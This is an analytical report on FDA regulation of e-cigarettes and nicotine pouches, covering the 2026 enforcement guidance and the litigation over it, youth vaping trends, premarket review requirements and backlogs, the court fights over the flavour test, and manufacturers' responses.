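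The FDA said in its notice announcing the guidance that it wanted an "orderly shift toward a regulated market", in which products backed by evidence would replace the unauthorised ones. It also expected more companies to apply. Raymond Niaura, a psychologist who studies tobacco dependence, saw some merit in this approach. He told AJMC's *FAQs* (2026) that the earlier policies may have discouraged companies from applying, because a review could take years while illicit sellers gained customers. He thought a well-regulated market had a better chance of keeping products from young people than an illicit one, but he acknowledged the plaintiffs' concern that a larger market would be hard to control.

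The argument has some force if the listed products take sales from illicit ones and the FDA uses the time it saves to remove the rest. But the FDA does not commit to any level of enforcement in the guidance.

The FDA again consulted nobody outside the agency beforehand, and it seems to have consulted few people inside it. Two staff members anonymously told the Associated Press that some of the officials responsible for enforcing vaping rules learned of the guidance the night before publication (*FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches*, 2026). Mitch Zeller, a former head of the tobacco centre, wondered whether the experts there had opposed the policy.

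### The lawsuit against the 2026 guidance

On 14 July 2026 many of the organisations that had won in 2019 sued the FDA again, joined by a parents' group, a pediatrician and a mother, according to Reuters' *US FDA sued for allowing unauthorized vaping products* (2026). They returned to the Maryland federal court because of their earlier victory, according to FDA Law Blog's *A New FDA Tobacco Enforcement Guidance Lawsuit*. They make much the same claims as before, that the FDA has no power to let companies sell unauthorised products, should have consulted the public, and did not explain why it had changed its position. They want the court to cancel the guidance and stop the FDA from keeping its list.

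The FDA has a somewhat better defence than it had in 2019. Lawyers writing in Regulatory Oversight in August 2026 expected it to argue that the new policy is narrower, since it covers only products whose applications have passed preliminary checks and excludes those that pose particular risks to children or safety. The 2017 policy let companies keep selling for five years without applying. The plaintiffs can answer that the new policy is broader in another way, because it lets new products onto the market. They can also cite the FDA's 2023 letter, in which the agency denied having the power it now claims to use. A new judge does not have to follow Grimm's ruling but will have to address his objection that the FDA had turned premarket review into review after sale, and that objection applies at least as well to the 2026 guidance.

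The case is still in its early stages. By the start of October 2026, the maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavoured e-liquid, had asked to join the case to defend the guidance, which was still in effect. The company told the court that a ruling against the guidance could force its products off the market, according to Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*.

On the other side, subsidiaries of the tobacco companies Altria and R.J. Reynolds want to overturn the FDA's rule on applications. They complain that slow reviews hold back their products for years while illegal Chinese ones fill the market (Law360, *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*). If the FDA replaces the rule, as it has said it may, it will also have to revise the 2026 guidance, because products qualify under the guidance only if they pass checks set out in the rule.

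### How much did deferral add to youth vaping?

The health organisations' case against deferral rests largely on the rise in e-cigarette use among teenagers. In a 2018 letter to the court (American Academy of Pediatrics, *Plaintiffs Letter Response to FDA Notice*), they blamed the FDA's 2017 decision "at least in significant part" for an epidemic of e-cigarette use. In the 2026 complaint they allege that the 2017 guidance contributed to the rise, and that Scott Gottlieb, then head of the FDA, acknowledged this. In the words they quote, Gottlieb acknowledges an "epidemic-level rise" but does not say that the guidance caused it.

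The best figures come from the National Youth Tobacco Survey, which asks students in grades 6 to 12, usually in the first half of the year, whether they have used each type of product in the past 30 days. The high school figures below for 2023 and 2024 come from *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Jamal, Park-Lee and colleagues), and those for 2025 come from *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026). The rest come from the survey's earlier annual results. The table leaves out 2021, when many students answered from home because of the pandemic.

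| Survey year | High school students using e-cigarettes | Federal policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | No premarket review of e-cigarettes |
| 2013 | 4.5% | Same |
| 2014 | 13.4% | Same |
| 2015 | 16.0% | Same |
| 2016 | 11.3% | Deeming rule about to take effect |
| 2017 | 11.7% | Applications due in 2018 |
| 2018 | 20.8% | Applications due in 2022 |
| 2019 | 27.5% | Same, until the May ruling |
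| 2020 | 19.6% | Court deadline ahead; FDA targets flavoured cartridges |
| 2022 | 14.1% | Court's year of protection over |
| 2023 | 10.0% | Same |
| 2024 | 7.8% | Same |
| 2025 | 7.1% | Same |

E-cigarette use among middle and high school students peaked at 20 percent in 2019, according to Science News' *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth*. By 2025 it had fallen to 5.2 percent, or about 1.4 million students. That is the latest result, and the FDA is still collecting data for 2026, according to its *National Youth Tobacco Survey*.

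Teenage vaping rose from 1.5 percent in 2011 to 16.0 percent in 2015, before the FDA had any review requirement for e-cigarettes to defer. Part of this rise may come from changes to the survey question in 2014 and 2015, as ALCS, a subsidiary of Altria, points out in its own analysis of the data. Use then fell in 2016, before the deeming rule took effect. Teenage vaping could therefore change a great deal in a year or two for reasons unrelated to the FDA's enforcement policy.

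The timing also makes it hard to blame the August 2017 guidance for most of the surge. High school use rose by 15.8 percentage points between 2017 and 2019, and 9.1 of those points had already appeared in the 2018 survey. Without the guidance, e-cigarette makers would still have had until November 2018 to apply, so the same products would have been on sale when students answered that survey. The guidance could have directly affected only the remaining 6.7 points, and probably not all of those. A company that applied by that deadline could have stayed on the market for another year, and Grimm himself noted that the more successful companies had ample money to apply.

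The guidance may have had an indirect effect earlier. A company that expects to sell freely until at least 2022 has more reason to spend on advertising and new flavours than one that expects to face a review in 2018. The survey cannot measure this effect.

The case against deferral is stronger if it covers the whole period from August 2016, because the FDA could have acted against any of these e-cigarettes from that date. If it had removed them from sale immediately, the surge of 2018 and 2019 would almost certainly have been smaller. But nobody in the Maryland case had proposed immediate removal, and it could have led some adults to return to cigarettes. A more realistic alternative is a shorter transition, such as the ten months that Grimm later allowed for applications, plus one year for review. A transition of that length starting in August 2016 would have ended in mid-2018, after students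 had answered that year's survey but before the peak of 2019. It might have prevented the last part of the rise if the FDA had enforced the deadline.

Deferral was also only one influence on how many teenagers took up vaping. The FDA told the court there was "substantial evidence" that manufacturers had targeted young people with sweet flavours and advertising, which were the companies' own decisions. The fall in teenage vaping after 2019 had several possible causes. Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019, an outbreak of lung injuries linked to vaping frightened many users, and schools closed in 2020. Use kept falling through 2025 even though unauthorised products, by then mostly disposables, were still easy to find.

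Deferral explains some of the rise, but probably less than the plaintiffs suggest, and the 2017 guidance accounts for only part of deferral's effect. This bears on their prediction that the 2026 guidance will do similar harm. Use is much lower now than in 2017, and many young users already buy illegal products, so a list of products the FDA tolerates may change less than the plaintiffs fear. But companies can now launch new flavoured products, which they could not lawfully do or count on the FDA to overlook in 2017.

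## What must an applicant prove, and what has the FDA decided?

Deferral let e-cigarette makers keep selling for a while, but to sell lawfully they needed an FDA order, which in practice meant a full application. By the end of September 2025, the FDA had granted 69 orders on full applications and issued about 1.49 million denials. Much of the gap between these figures comes from how the FDA counts products, so they don't by themselves show a near-total ban.

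### The public health standard

To decide whether selling a product would be appropriate for the protection of the public health, the FDA weighs, across the whole population, how likely the product is to lead tobacco users to stop and how likely it is to lead people who don't use tobacco to start. Judge Huie (2026) explained this test for the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, in *Drip More LLC v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*.

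Suppose a new e-cigarette would get 10,000 smokers to switch completely, but 4,000 teenagers who had never smoked would take it up. Congress didn't specify how to weigh one group against the other, so the FDA has to decide whether the benefit outweighs the harm. When the agency proposed the deeming rule in 2014, it described only the easy cases. It said the effect could be positive if few young people start and many smokers quit, or negative if many young people start or few smokers quit.

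According to the Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), the FDA has since refused to list criteria that every product must meet and has promised to judge each product on its whole application. This leaves room for unforeseen products, but it also means that a company cannot work out beforehand how much evidence will be enough.

### What goes into an application, and what it costs

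The statute requires the company to submit reports of all studies of the product's health risks, including studies of whether it is less risky than other tobacco products. The company must also list the ingredients and parts, describe how it makes the product, address any applicable product standard, and supply labels and any samples the FDA reasonably requires. The FDA may also ask for other relevant information.

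The FDA's *Premarket Tobacco Product Applications and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2021) requires applicants to submit design measurements, test methods and results, and studies of how users and non-users are likely to behave. The agency said the rule was meant to make submission and review more efficient. At a meeting in February 2026, FDA scientists described what they examine in an e-cigarette application, including chemicals that leach into the liquid, the speed at which nicotine reaches the blood, and the extra lifetime risk of cancer. This account of the meeting comes from a complaint by Helix Innovations (2026), a nicotine pouch maker owned by Altria that is suing to overturn the rule.

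The FDA estimates that a company needs an average of 1,713 hours to prepare an application, including 213 for an environmental assessment (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review*, 2024). That is about ten months of full-time work for one person. The time ranges from 50 hours for a product very similar to others to 5,000 for a complex product from an inexperienced company. The 1,713 hours cover a bundle of 6 to 11 related products that share the same evidence, so the average per product is roughly 160 to 290 hours.

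In 2016 the FDA expected the deeming rule to cost each e-cigarette maker between $827,000 and $1.21 million in the first year, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. In its *Premarket Tobacco Product Applications and Recordkeeping Requirements Final Rule Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2021), the agency acknowledged that the 2021 rule would make applications more expensive to prepare.

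Manufacturers consider the burden much heavier than the FDA estimates, but they mostly complain about the amount of information required. One company told the FDA in 2019 that the proposed rule contained nearly 100 information requirements, significantly more than for a prescription drug or medical device. Helix and its sister company NJOY mention applications of thousands of pages, but give no figure in hours or dollars to compare with the FDA's. The FDA's average probably understates the cost for a flavoured e-cigarette, because its notice counts working hours but lists no capital or operating costs, and a company that wants to sell a fruit flavour may need a clinical trial.

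### The three stages of review

The FDA reviews an application in three stages, according to its *Tobacco Product Applications*, a page of statistics and definitions. At acceptance, staff check administrative requirements, such as whether the company has used the right forms. At filing, they do a preliminary scientific check for missing information. Specialists in fields such as chemistry, toxicology, engineering and epidemiology then begin the full scientific review. They can write to the company about gaps before the FDA grants or denies the order.

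A company that receives a denial can answer the FDA's objections in a shorter resubmission, which the agency expects to take a third of the original hours. A company whose application failed at acceptance or filing can't do this, because the FDA has no finished review to build on. A company that has won an order and then changes the product can file a supplement, which takes about a quarter of the original effort. Companies with an order must send the FDA regular reports, and must report serious and unexpected harm within 15 days of hearing about it.

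### When do the 180 days start?

The 180-day limit runs from the "receipt of an application", and the FDA and the Altria companies disagree about what counts as receipt.

Under the 2021 rule, the FDA's review period starts when the agency has the last information it needs for a complete application. This information usually includes product samples, which a company can send only after the FDA has accepted the application and asked for them. The agency set no time limit for accepting or filing applications because it wanted some flexibility while it gained experience.

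In practice the FDA started counting the 180 days even later, from the start of the scientific review, according to a 2023 audit by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services that the complaint quotes. Staff had thought it almost impossible to review millions of products within 180 days of receiving the applications. Even counted this way, the FDA missed the limit, since the scientific review alone took between 483 and 633 days for the 15 authorised products in the audit. For later applications, the agency began tracking the time from the acceptance stage.

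Helix Innovations and NJOY argue that receipt means the day the application arrives, since otherwise the FDA can put off its own deadline by asking for more. They are right about the incentive, but their reading of the statute is less secure. They object that the rule doesn't start the clock until samples arrive and say the statute doesn't mention samples, yet samples appear in their own list of what the statute requires. The FDA therefore has some basis for treating an application without samples as incomplete. It is much harder to justify forbidding a company to send samples with its application and then treating the application as incomplete without them.

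A missed deadline does not authorise the product, so the company has to go on waiting.

### One application from start to finish

Helix's on! PLUS nicotine pouches show how the stages work. In June 2024 the company applied to sell nine products: mint, tobacco and wintergreen pouches, each in 6, 9 and 12 milligram strengths.

| Date | What happened | Days since first application |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2024 | Helix applies for nine products | 0 |
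| 20 December 2024 | FDA refuses to accept the applications | 179 |
| 23 December 2024 | Helix applies again | 182 |
| 21 June 2025 | 180 days have passed since the second application | 362 |
| 19 December 2025 | FDA authorises the 6 and 9 milligram pouches | 543 |
| 2 September 2026 | The 12 milligram pouches are still waiting | 800 |

Helix says the only reason for the refusal was that it had used an earlier version of an FDA form. The FDA has not given its account, but it does list incorrect forms among its reasons for refusing applications. The refusal came one day before the deadline under Helix's reading of the law, but under the FDA's reading the time limit had not yet started to run.

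The six products that the FDA authorised are the ones Helix first applied for in June 2024. Their flavours and strengths match the list in NACS's *FDA Authorizes Marketing of Six Nicotine Pouches* (2025). The FDA said it completed the review "in record time". The review took 361 days from the second application, about twice the statutory limit, and almost 18 months from the first.

Checking the version of a form takes minutes, so the application must have spent nearly all of the 179 days in a queue. The FDA could have saved Helix six months by checking the forms on arrival. In November 2024 the agency described plans for an online portal whose built-in forms would flag missing information before a company submits.

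Helix has waited longer for decisions on other products. It says it applied for 45 of its original on! pouches on 15 May 2020 and still had no decision in September 2026.

### What the FDA has decided

The totals below add up the outcomes from October 2019 to 30 September 2025, using the latest version of the FDA's *PMTA Acceptance Phase Metrics* that shows every year.

| Outcome | Number of products |
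|---|---|
| Applications received | 26,644,627 |
| Refused at acceptance | 19,751,826 |
| Refused at filing | 5,167,783 |
| Denied | 1,488,690 |
| Withdrawn, or closed because of an error | 83,273 |
| Granted | 69 |
| Still pending (the remainder) | about 153,000 |

The FDA warns that the figures in its *PMTA Metrics for Acceptance, Filing and Review/Action Phases*, updated to March 2026, are accurate only to within about 10 percent. The number still pending is a small difference between very large numbers, so it could be much less accurate, but it is close to the federal auditors' figure of almost 132,000 at the end of 2025. In their complaint, Helix and NJOY calculated 130,900 for March 2026, but elsewhere they refer to a backlog of "millions".

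The number of applications the FDA received by the court's deadline of 9 September 2020 is uncertain. In February 2021 the agency put it at 4.8 million products. *Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health* (Yagi, Lushniak and Miller, 2023) gives about 6.5 million for e-cigarettes. A later FDA table shows 8 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2020, including over a million received after the deadline. The count presumably rose as staff worked through the files, since a single submission can cover thousands of products.

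The raw approval rate is a poor measure of how strict the FDA is, because any difference between two products makes them legally separate. A company that sells 50 flavours of e-liquid, each in five nicotine strengths and four mixtures of base liquid, needs authorisation for 1,000 products. If its application lacks one essential study, the FDA's table shows 1,000 failures.

One company applied for more than 17 million products in the 2021 fiscal year, almost two-thirds of all the applications in the table. The FDA acted on them two years later, when its refusals at the acceptance stage jumped to 17.3 million. Without that company, the total would fall from 26.6 million to under 10 million, with no change in how strict the FDA was.

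The success rate for bundles describes a company's prospects far better than the ratio of one grant for every 21,600 denials. In its 2024 notice, the FDA assumed that it would receive 24 bundles a year and, based on its experience from 2020 to 2023, authorise an average of three. On these figures, about one bundle in eight succeeds and 58 percent fail at acceptance. The estimate is rough, and elsewhere in the same notice the FDA expects 215 bundles a year.

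Still, the totals show that the FDA refused about 94 percent of applications at acceptance or filing, before any full scientific review. These refusals mean that the paperwork was inadequate, but they don't show whether the products would have helped or harmed public health. The 69 grants went to 39 e-cigarette products, 24 products in a category that is mostly nicotine pouches, four heated tobacco products and two cigarettes.

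By contrast, the FDA issued most of its denials, 1.2 million of them, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2021. It could work so fast because it had settled on one piece of evidence it required for flavoured e-cigarettes, and most applications lacked it.

### The unwritten test for flavours

The FDA started from surveys in which young people strongly preferred e-cigarettes in flavours other than tobacco. Adult smokers who want to switch can already use tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes, which interest few teenagers. The FDA therefore reasoned that a mango or candy flavour adds to public health only if it gets more smokers to switch than a tobacco flavour does, and by enough to outweigh the extra risk to young people. It wanted each company to prove this for its own products, preferably with a randomised trial or a study that followed the same smokers over time. Judges call this requirement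 the comparative-efficacy standard.

The reasoning is sound within limits, but the FDA did not put the test in its 2021 rule, and many companies learned of it from their denials. Drip More, which sells e-liquids such as "Berry Dweebz" and "Strawberry Bubblegum", applied for 64 products on the day of the 2020 deadline. It sent a marketing plan, its contracts with retailers, some sales data and a customer survey. The FDA found that the survey did not cover the specific products, track switching over time or compare flavours. The agency denied the applications in October 2021 without assessing the rest of the evidence.

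Several companies sued, arguing that the FDA had unlawfully changed its position because its earlier guidance had suggested that long-term studies would probably not be necessary. The full bench of the Fifth Circuit agreed in 2024. In 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *FDA v. Wages & White Lion Investments*. It held that the FDA had not unlawfully changed its position on fruit, candy and dessert flavours, and that the public health standard is "inherently comparative". The Court expressly left open whether the FDA should have consulted the public before adopting the test.

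Appeals courts took up that question in the summer of 2026 and disagreed. In June a Fifth Circuit panel ruled that the test was not a product standard, for which the tobacco law has its own consultation procedure. According to the FDA Law Blog, the panel called the test "a balancing test, not a ban" and a method for applying the public health standard. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit upheld Drip More's denials and held that neither the tobacco law nor general administrative law required consultation. Nine days later, in a group of seven cases led by the e-liquid maker NicQuid, another Fifth Circuit panel held that general administrative law did require consultation.

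The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before the rule binds the public. The FDA replied that it had made no rule. It said it had decided applications one at a time, and that agencies may develop policy that way. According to Spencer Fane's *Fifth Circuit Determines FDA's E-Cigarette Review Standard Violated Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026), Judge Andrew Oldham said at the hearing that he could not think of another example in administrative law of an agency doing this.

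The Fifth Circuit gave three reasons for treating the test as a rule. The test applied to anyone who might want to sell a flavoured e-cigarette, it left FDA staff no real discretion, and officials had developed it internally for future use rather than deriving it from the facts of a particular case. The judges relied partly on internal memos. Under one from 2021, which the FDA later withdrew, reviewers ticked a box if an application contained the right kind of study. Two memos from October 2022 extended the test to menthol, which the agency had earlier said it would treat separately. According to these memos, the head of the tobacco centre had told its science office to treat menthol like other flavours.

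The memos are strong evidence, but the judges' argument from numbers is weaker. They found it implausible that more than a million denials could rest on practically the same facts, and took the tiny approval rate as a sign of a ban in practice. A million similar denials are quite plausible, though, when companies apply for thousands of nearly identical liquids and leave out the same study.

The ruling is also stronger on fairness than on health policy. The companies had no say in the test and no chance to add the missing study once they knew it was required. But the FDA would have had good reasons to adopt the same test after consulting the public. Some companies argue that official surveys show minors do not use most of their products, so the FDA should not judge a small brand by the general appeal of flavours. That is a fair point to raise in a consultation, but a brand that few teenagers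 use now could become popular once it has FDA authorisation and wider distribution.

The ruling does not authorise any product. Keller and Heckman represented the companies, and its *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* acknowledges that the court did not reject the test on its merits. The FDA had said in draft guidance from March 2026 that its approach to flavours had not changed. Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) expected the FDA to appeal.

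Until a higher court settles the disagreement, a company's chances of overturning a denial depend partly on where it sues. The tobacco law lets a company sue in Washington, D.C., or in its home region. But the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, let NicQuid, whose main office is elsewhere, sue there because a Texas vape shop had joined the case. Other companies could do the same.

### The first fruit flavours

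On 5 May 2026 the FDA authorised e-cigarettes in flavours other than tobacco or menthol for the first time. The maker, a small Los Angeles company called Glas, addressed the risk to young people in another way, by restricting who can use the device. The user must prove their age with government identification and pair the device with a phone, and the device stops working if the two are separated. The app also checks at random that the registered owner is using it. According to the FDA (2026), most adults in the company's research could complete the age check, while people under 21 could not.

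A month later the FDA published a six-page memo explaining the decision. The Associated Press described it in ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026). In a three-month study, smokers who tried Glas products were much more likely to switch completely. But there was no statistically significant difference between those who used the mango and blueberry flavours and those who used a tobacco flavour. Juul and NJOY had shown such a difference for menthol. FDA staff wrote in the memo that Glas did not have to show one, because young people were unlikely to use its products.

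That is consistent with the logic of the flavour test. The FDA asked for an extra benefit to adults to offset an extra risk to young people, so if the lock removes that risk, the extra benefit is no longer necessary. The decision then depends on how well the lock works outside a study, for instance when an adult unlocks the device and hands it to a teenager. The FDA is requiring Glas to measure this and report back.

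The memo gives outsiders little basis for judging the decision. It omits the number of smokers in the study, so readers cannot tell whether the flavours worked equally well or the study was too small to detect a difference. By contrast, the memo on Juul's menthol products ran to more than 90 pages and drew on research with 50,000 people. The application's history adds to the doubts, because FDA scientists first rejected it, then approved several flavours in February 2026, but a senior official blocked them. None of this shows that the final decision was wrong, but a fuller memo would have made it easier to defend.

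### Faster reviews and a new rule

In September 2025 the FDA began a pilot programme to speed up its review of nicotine pouches. Reviewers talked to applicants as questions came up, instead of relying on formal letters. The first products the FDA authorised under the pilot were Helix's six on! PLUS pouches. It authorised eleven Zyn Ultra products in the summer of 2026, according to CStore Decisions, a convenience-store trade magazine. A week later, outside the pilot, it authorised a tobacco pod and a menthol pod for the JUUL2 e-cigarette.

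The FDA also announced in May 2026 that, for the first time in years, no applications were waiting for acceptance. The on! PLUS review took 361 days, while federal auditors found that completed reviews took 507 days on average. But the FDA chose which products to include in the pilot, so the pilot is weak evidence of how quickly the agency could review everything else. The agency stopped adding products to the pilot in May.

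Helix and NJOY, along with a trade association and two shops, filed their lawsuit in a federal court in Texas on 2 September 2026. They want the court to strike down the 2021 rule and order the FDA to adopt a process that meets the 180-day limit. They argue that the agency never explained how it could meet the limit with millions of applications already waiting, and that it dismissed proposals for a simpler route for products that people do not smoke.

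The companies blame the rule for the backlog and for the spread of illegal products, but their own figures contradict much of this. About 25.4 million applications arrived in the two years before the FDA issued the rule, and Helix's longest-waiting applications date from 2020. The rule could not have caused the backlog that existed before it, though it may have slowed reviews after 2021.

The two companies that sued also want the court to stop the FDA from enforcing the law against any of their products that have waited more than 180 days for a decision. This would give the FDA a strong reason to decide on time. It would also let those two companies, and no others, put products on the market because the agency was slow, without any finding that the products were good for public health.

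Courts have reached different conclusions about the rule's costs. Tobacco Reporter's *Fifth Circuit Affirms FDA's Vape Rule* reports that the Fifth Circuit rejected a challenge from smaller e-liquid companies, which argued that the FDA had ignored the burden on small firms and relied on cost estimates from 2016. But in June 2026, a federal judge in Florida found that the FDA had wrongly assigned some of the rule's costs to the deeming rule, in an order that Helix and NJOY quote.

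On 28 September, the FDA announced that it might replace the 2021 rule and listed the Texas lawsuit, filed less than four weeks earlier, among the developments it was reviewing. It promised to take public comment on any changes and to keep deciding applications in the meantime under the same public health standard.

The FDA could fix some of the delays fairly easily with a new rule. It could accept samples with the application, let companies correct an outdated form without starting again, and set time limits for acceptance and filing. It could also publish the test for flavours, which would answer the Fifth Circuit's objection. It has less freedom to change what evidence applicants must submit. The Fifth Circuit held, in rejecting the smaller companies' challenge, that the duty to submit all known information about health risks comes from the statute, so the FDA cannot waive it by regulation.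 Only Congress could change that duty, the public health standard or the 180-day limit.

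## How did manufacturers respond to the burden of review?

Some e-cigarette makers applied to the FDA and waited. Others filed millions of applications, switched to products the agency was not policing, or sold without applying. By December 2025, nearly 70 percent of the money Americans spent on e-cigarettes in convenience and grocery stores went to products the FDA had not authorized.

### Launching before August 2016

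The deeming rule gave e-cigarette makers a reason to get as many products as possible on sale by 8 August 2016, because the deferrals over the next few years covered only products on sale by then. The makers also had plenty of warning, since the FDA proposed the rule in 2014 and published the final version 90 days before it took effect.

There is little direct evidence of how many companies launched products because of the 2016 deadline. No public list records when products entered the market, according to Ali, Mahoney and colleagues (2026) in *E-Cigarette Directory Laws, Sales, and Product Availability From 3 Early-Adopting US States*. Application counts are not a good substitute. Companies had applied for nearly 6.7 million products by the court's deadline in September 2020, according to the FDA (2023), but many of these had never been on sale. The market was also growing fast before the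 rule. Vaping among high school students rose tenfold between 2011 and 2015, so many of the products launched in 2016 would have appeared without a deadline.

Some companies may also have backdated their products' launch dates. In Alabama and Louisiana, a maker can keep an unauthorised e-cigarette in the shops by swearing that it was on sale on 8 August 2016 and that the company applied by the 2020 deadline. State officials have no independent source to check the launch date against. The FDA, by contrast, asks for dated proof of sale before it confirms a 2007 exemption.

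### Filing applications in bulk

JD Nova Group, a Texas company that makes e-liquids, applied to sell more than 4.5 million products by the September 2020 deadline. That was about two-thirds of all the applications the FDA had received, according to the vaping news site Vaping360. At one minute per application, one person working full time would need more than 35 years to write that many, so the company must have generated most of them from shared text.

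In August 2021 the FDA refused to file these JD Nova applications because most of them lacked an environmental assessment. The FDA (2021) told the company to take the products off the market or risk enforcement. It kept reviewing JD Nova's other applications. The FDA's first denials covered about 55,000 flavoured products from JD Nova and other companies.

Once a company has written one application, copying it for another nicotine strength costs almost nothing. If the copy arrived by the deadline and the product had been on sale in 2016, it also gave the product up to a year of protection from enforcement. Filing so many copies looks like a deliberate attempt to flood the agency, but it could also result from the filing rules. Filter's *Why the FDA Denied 4.5 Million Product Applications From One Vape Company* notes that each minor variant and component needed its own application, and attributes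 the FDA's refusal of JD Nova's applications to technicalities that are hardest on small companies. The need for separate applications explains JD Nova's filings less well than other firms', because many of its 4.5 million products were not on the market.

The wish for protection cannot explain most bulk filing either. The FDA received applications for more than 18 million products after the deadline, when an application no longer protected anything. Most of these came from the company that applied for about 17 million products, which CSP Daily News' *FDA Reviews 99% of Tobacco Applications* identifies as an e-liquid maker. The company most likely applied for so many because extra variants were cheap to add.

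The applications made less work for the FDA than their number suggests. The agency disposed of JD Nova's 4.5 million applications with one letter, though it sent that letter eleven months after the deadline, while other companies were waiting for decisions.

### Leaving the design alone

Under FDA guidance, any change makes a product new, even one "so minor that it is not even capable of being quantified". Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026) quotes this line and the guidance's example of a manufacturer that switches the antimicrobial agent in the paper around a cigarette filter. By the same logic, an e-cigarette maker that discovers a battery fault and fits a better battery has a new product, which it cannot lawfully sell without FDA authorization, so a cautious company would leave the device unchanged. Before 2020, the company would also have lost its deferral by making the change, because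 the improved version was not on sale in August 2016.

Most of the evidence that companies did so comes from the companies themselves. NJOY, which Altria owns, filed supplements for its Ace device and pods on 19 November 2025 and later resubmitted the application for the device. It sued 287 days after the original filing, when it still had no decision. In 2019 Philip Morris warned the FDA that complex applications would delay products with the potential to reduce harm. The first Juul went on sale in 2015, and the FDA authorised its successor, the JUUL2, only in the summer of 2026. But the FDA had denied the original device in 2022 and did not authorise it until 2025, so much of that wait may have been unrelated to the rule on changes.

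None of these examples involves a company holding back a safety repair because of review. The risk that a company would do so follows logically from the rule, but it is still an inference.

The freeze mainly affects companies that obey the law, because companies that ignore the rule change their products all the time. *New E-cigarette Sales Data from CDC Foundation's Monitoring Tobacco Project* (Gromov, 2026) reports that tracked stores sold 6,957 different e-cigarette products in the six months to 22 March 2026, 94 percent of them disposables.

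Those companies can still rename an authorised product without a new order from the FDA, but they need its permission to change the product itself, even to fit a safer battery. *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025* (Schoute, Kittle and colleagues, 2026) found Vuse pods on sale as "Prismatic Golden Spark Tobacco" that probably matched an authorised pod called "Golden Tobacco". Such near matches made up 8.1 percent of e-cigarette sales.

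### Closing, selling up, and who holds the authorisations

An application costs roughly the same whether a product sells a thousand units or a million, so the burden is heaviest for small firms. Few shops that mixed their own liquids could have paid the roughly $1 million that the FDA expected each maker to spend in the first year, and some must have stopped making them. Reliable counts of closures are hard to find, and these firms faced other pressures in the same years, when some states banned flavours and the pandemic closed many shops.

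A small company with an authorisation has something valuable to sell. The FDA authorised NJOY's Ace e-cigarette in April 2022, and Altria bought NJOY the following year. Altria had just given up its stake in Juul and needed another e-cigarette, so it might have bought NJOY even without the authorisation, but the purchase did include the FDA orders.

Four brands held all 39 e-cigarette authorisations in July 2025, according to *Cross-sectional comparison of sociodemographic and tobacco use characteristics of U.S. adults*. The table adds Glas, which received its first order for fruit flavours in May 2026.

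| Brand | Owner today | First e-cigarette order | Did a cigarette maker own it then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuse | British American Tobacco, through R.J. Reynolds | October 2021 | Yes |
| Logic | Japan Tobacco | March 2022 | Yes |
| NJOY | Altria | April 2022 | No |
| Juul | Juul Labs | July 2025 | No |
| Glas | Glas | 2026 | No |

Critics of the FDA often claim that review favours large incumbents. The table only partly supports this claim for cigarette companies, since three of the five brands were not owned by one when they won their first order. It gives more support for well-funded companies in general, since Juul and NJOY were already among the three best-selling brands and Glas is the only small company on the list. The economists Kenkel and Phillips (2026), in *Illegal markets for cigarettes and e-cigarettes*, suggest that the large role of cigarette companies in the legal market may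 reflect the cost of getting authorised. They describe the result as a highly concentrated legal market alongside a much more competitive illegal one.

Cost is probably not the whole reason. Until 2026 the FDA authorised only tobacco and menthol flavours, in closed devices that users cannot refill with their own liquid. The big brands already sold such products, while many small firms specialised in bottled liquids in fruit and dessert flavours. The FDA's test for flavours would have shut out most of these small firms even if applications had been free.

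The incumbents' advantage is also limited to the legal market, and review exposed them to competitors that sold without authorisation. The combined share of Vuse, Juul and NJOY in the convenience-store market fell from 68.3 percent in 2022 to 57.5 percent in 2024, according to *Regional variations and market share of FDA-authorised products* (Ganz, Lavake and colleagues, 2025). In 2024 Geek Bar, a Chinese disposable brand with no authorisation, took 17.8 percent and became the third-best seller.

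This may be why large tobacco companies support state directory laws, which generally allow shops to sell only e-cigarettes on an official list. Sixteen states had passed such laws by June 2026. Ali and colleagues compared sales in Louisiana after it published its list in November 2023 with sales in a weighted mix of states without one. The number of different products on sale fell by an average of 54 percent relative to this benchmark. Sales of menthol cartridges rose by 50 percent, mainly because of Vuse Alto menthol, which has no FDA authorisation.

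### Moving to products outside current enforcement

In 2020 the FDA concentrated its enforcement on flavoured cartridges and left most flavoured disposables alone. Cartridge makers largely complied. The share of cartridges sold in tobacco or menthol flavours rose from about 74 percent in January 2020 to 99.5 percent by December 2022, according to the CDC Foundation's *New Study Highlights Increased Sales of E-Cigarettes in Flavors Appealing to Youth*. (The foundation is a charity that supports the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.) Over the same period, the share of disposables in those flavours fell from 19.5 to 7.9 percent.

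Monthly sales of disposable e-cigarettes in tracked stores rose from 4.0 million units in February 2020 to 10.6 million in March 2026. Sales of other e-cigarettes fell from about 11.5 million to 7.7 million. Disposables gained more than the others lost, so they also expanded the market.

The gap in enforcement explains why fruit and sweet flavours disappeared from cartridges just as they took over disposables. A preference for disposables would not explain that shift, though buyers may have had one. Disposables need no refills, and the newer ones hold a lot of liquid and deliver nicotine quickly, a combination that Kenkel and Phillips think consumers value. The enforcement gap explains the later growth in disposables less well, because sales kept rising after the FDA had begun to send warning letters to sellers and seize shipments. Sales were 12.5 million units in December 2024, according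 to Truth Initiative's *Monitoring a Changing Tobacco Product Market in the United States*.

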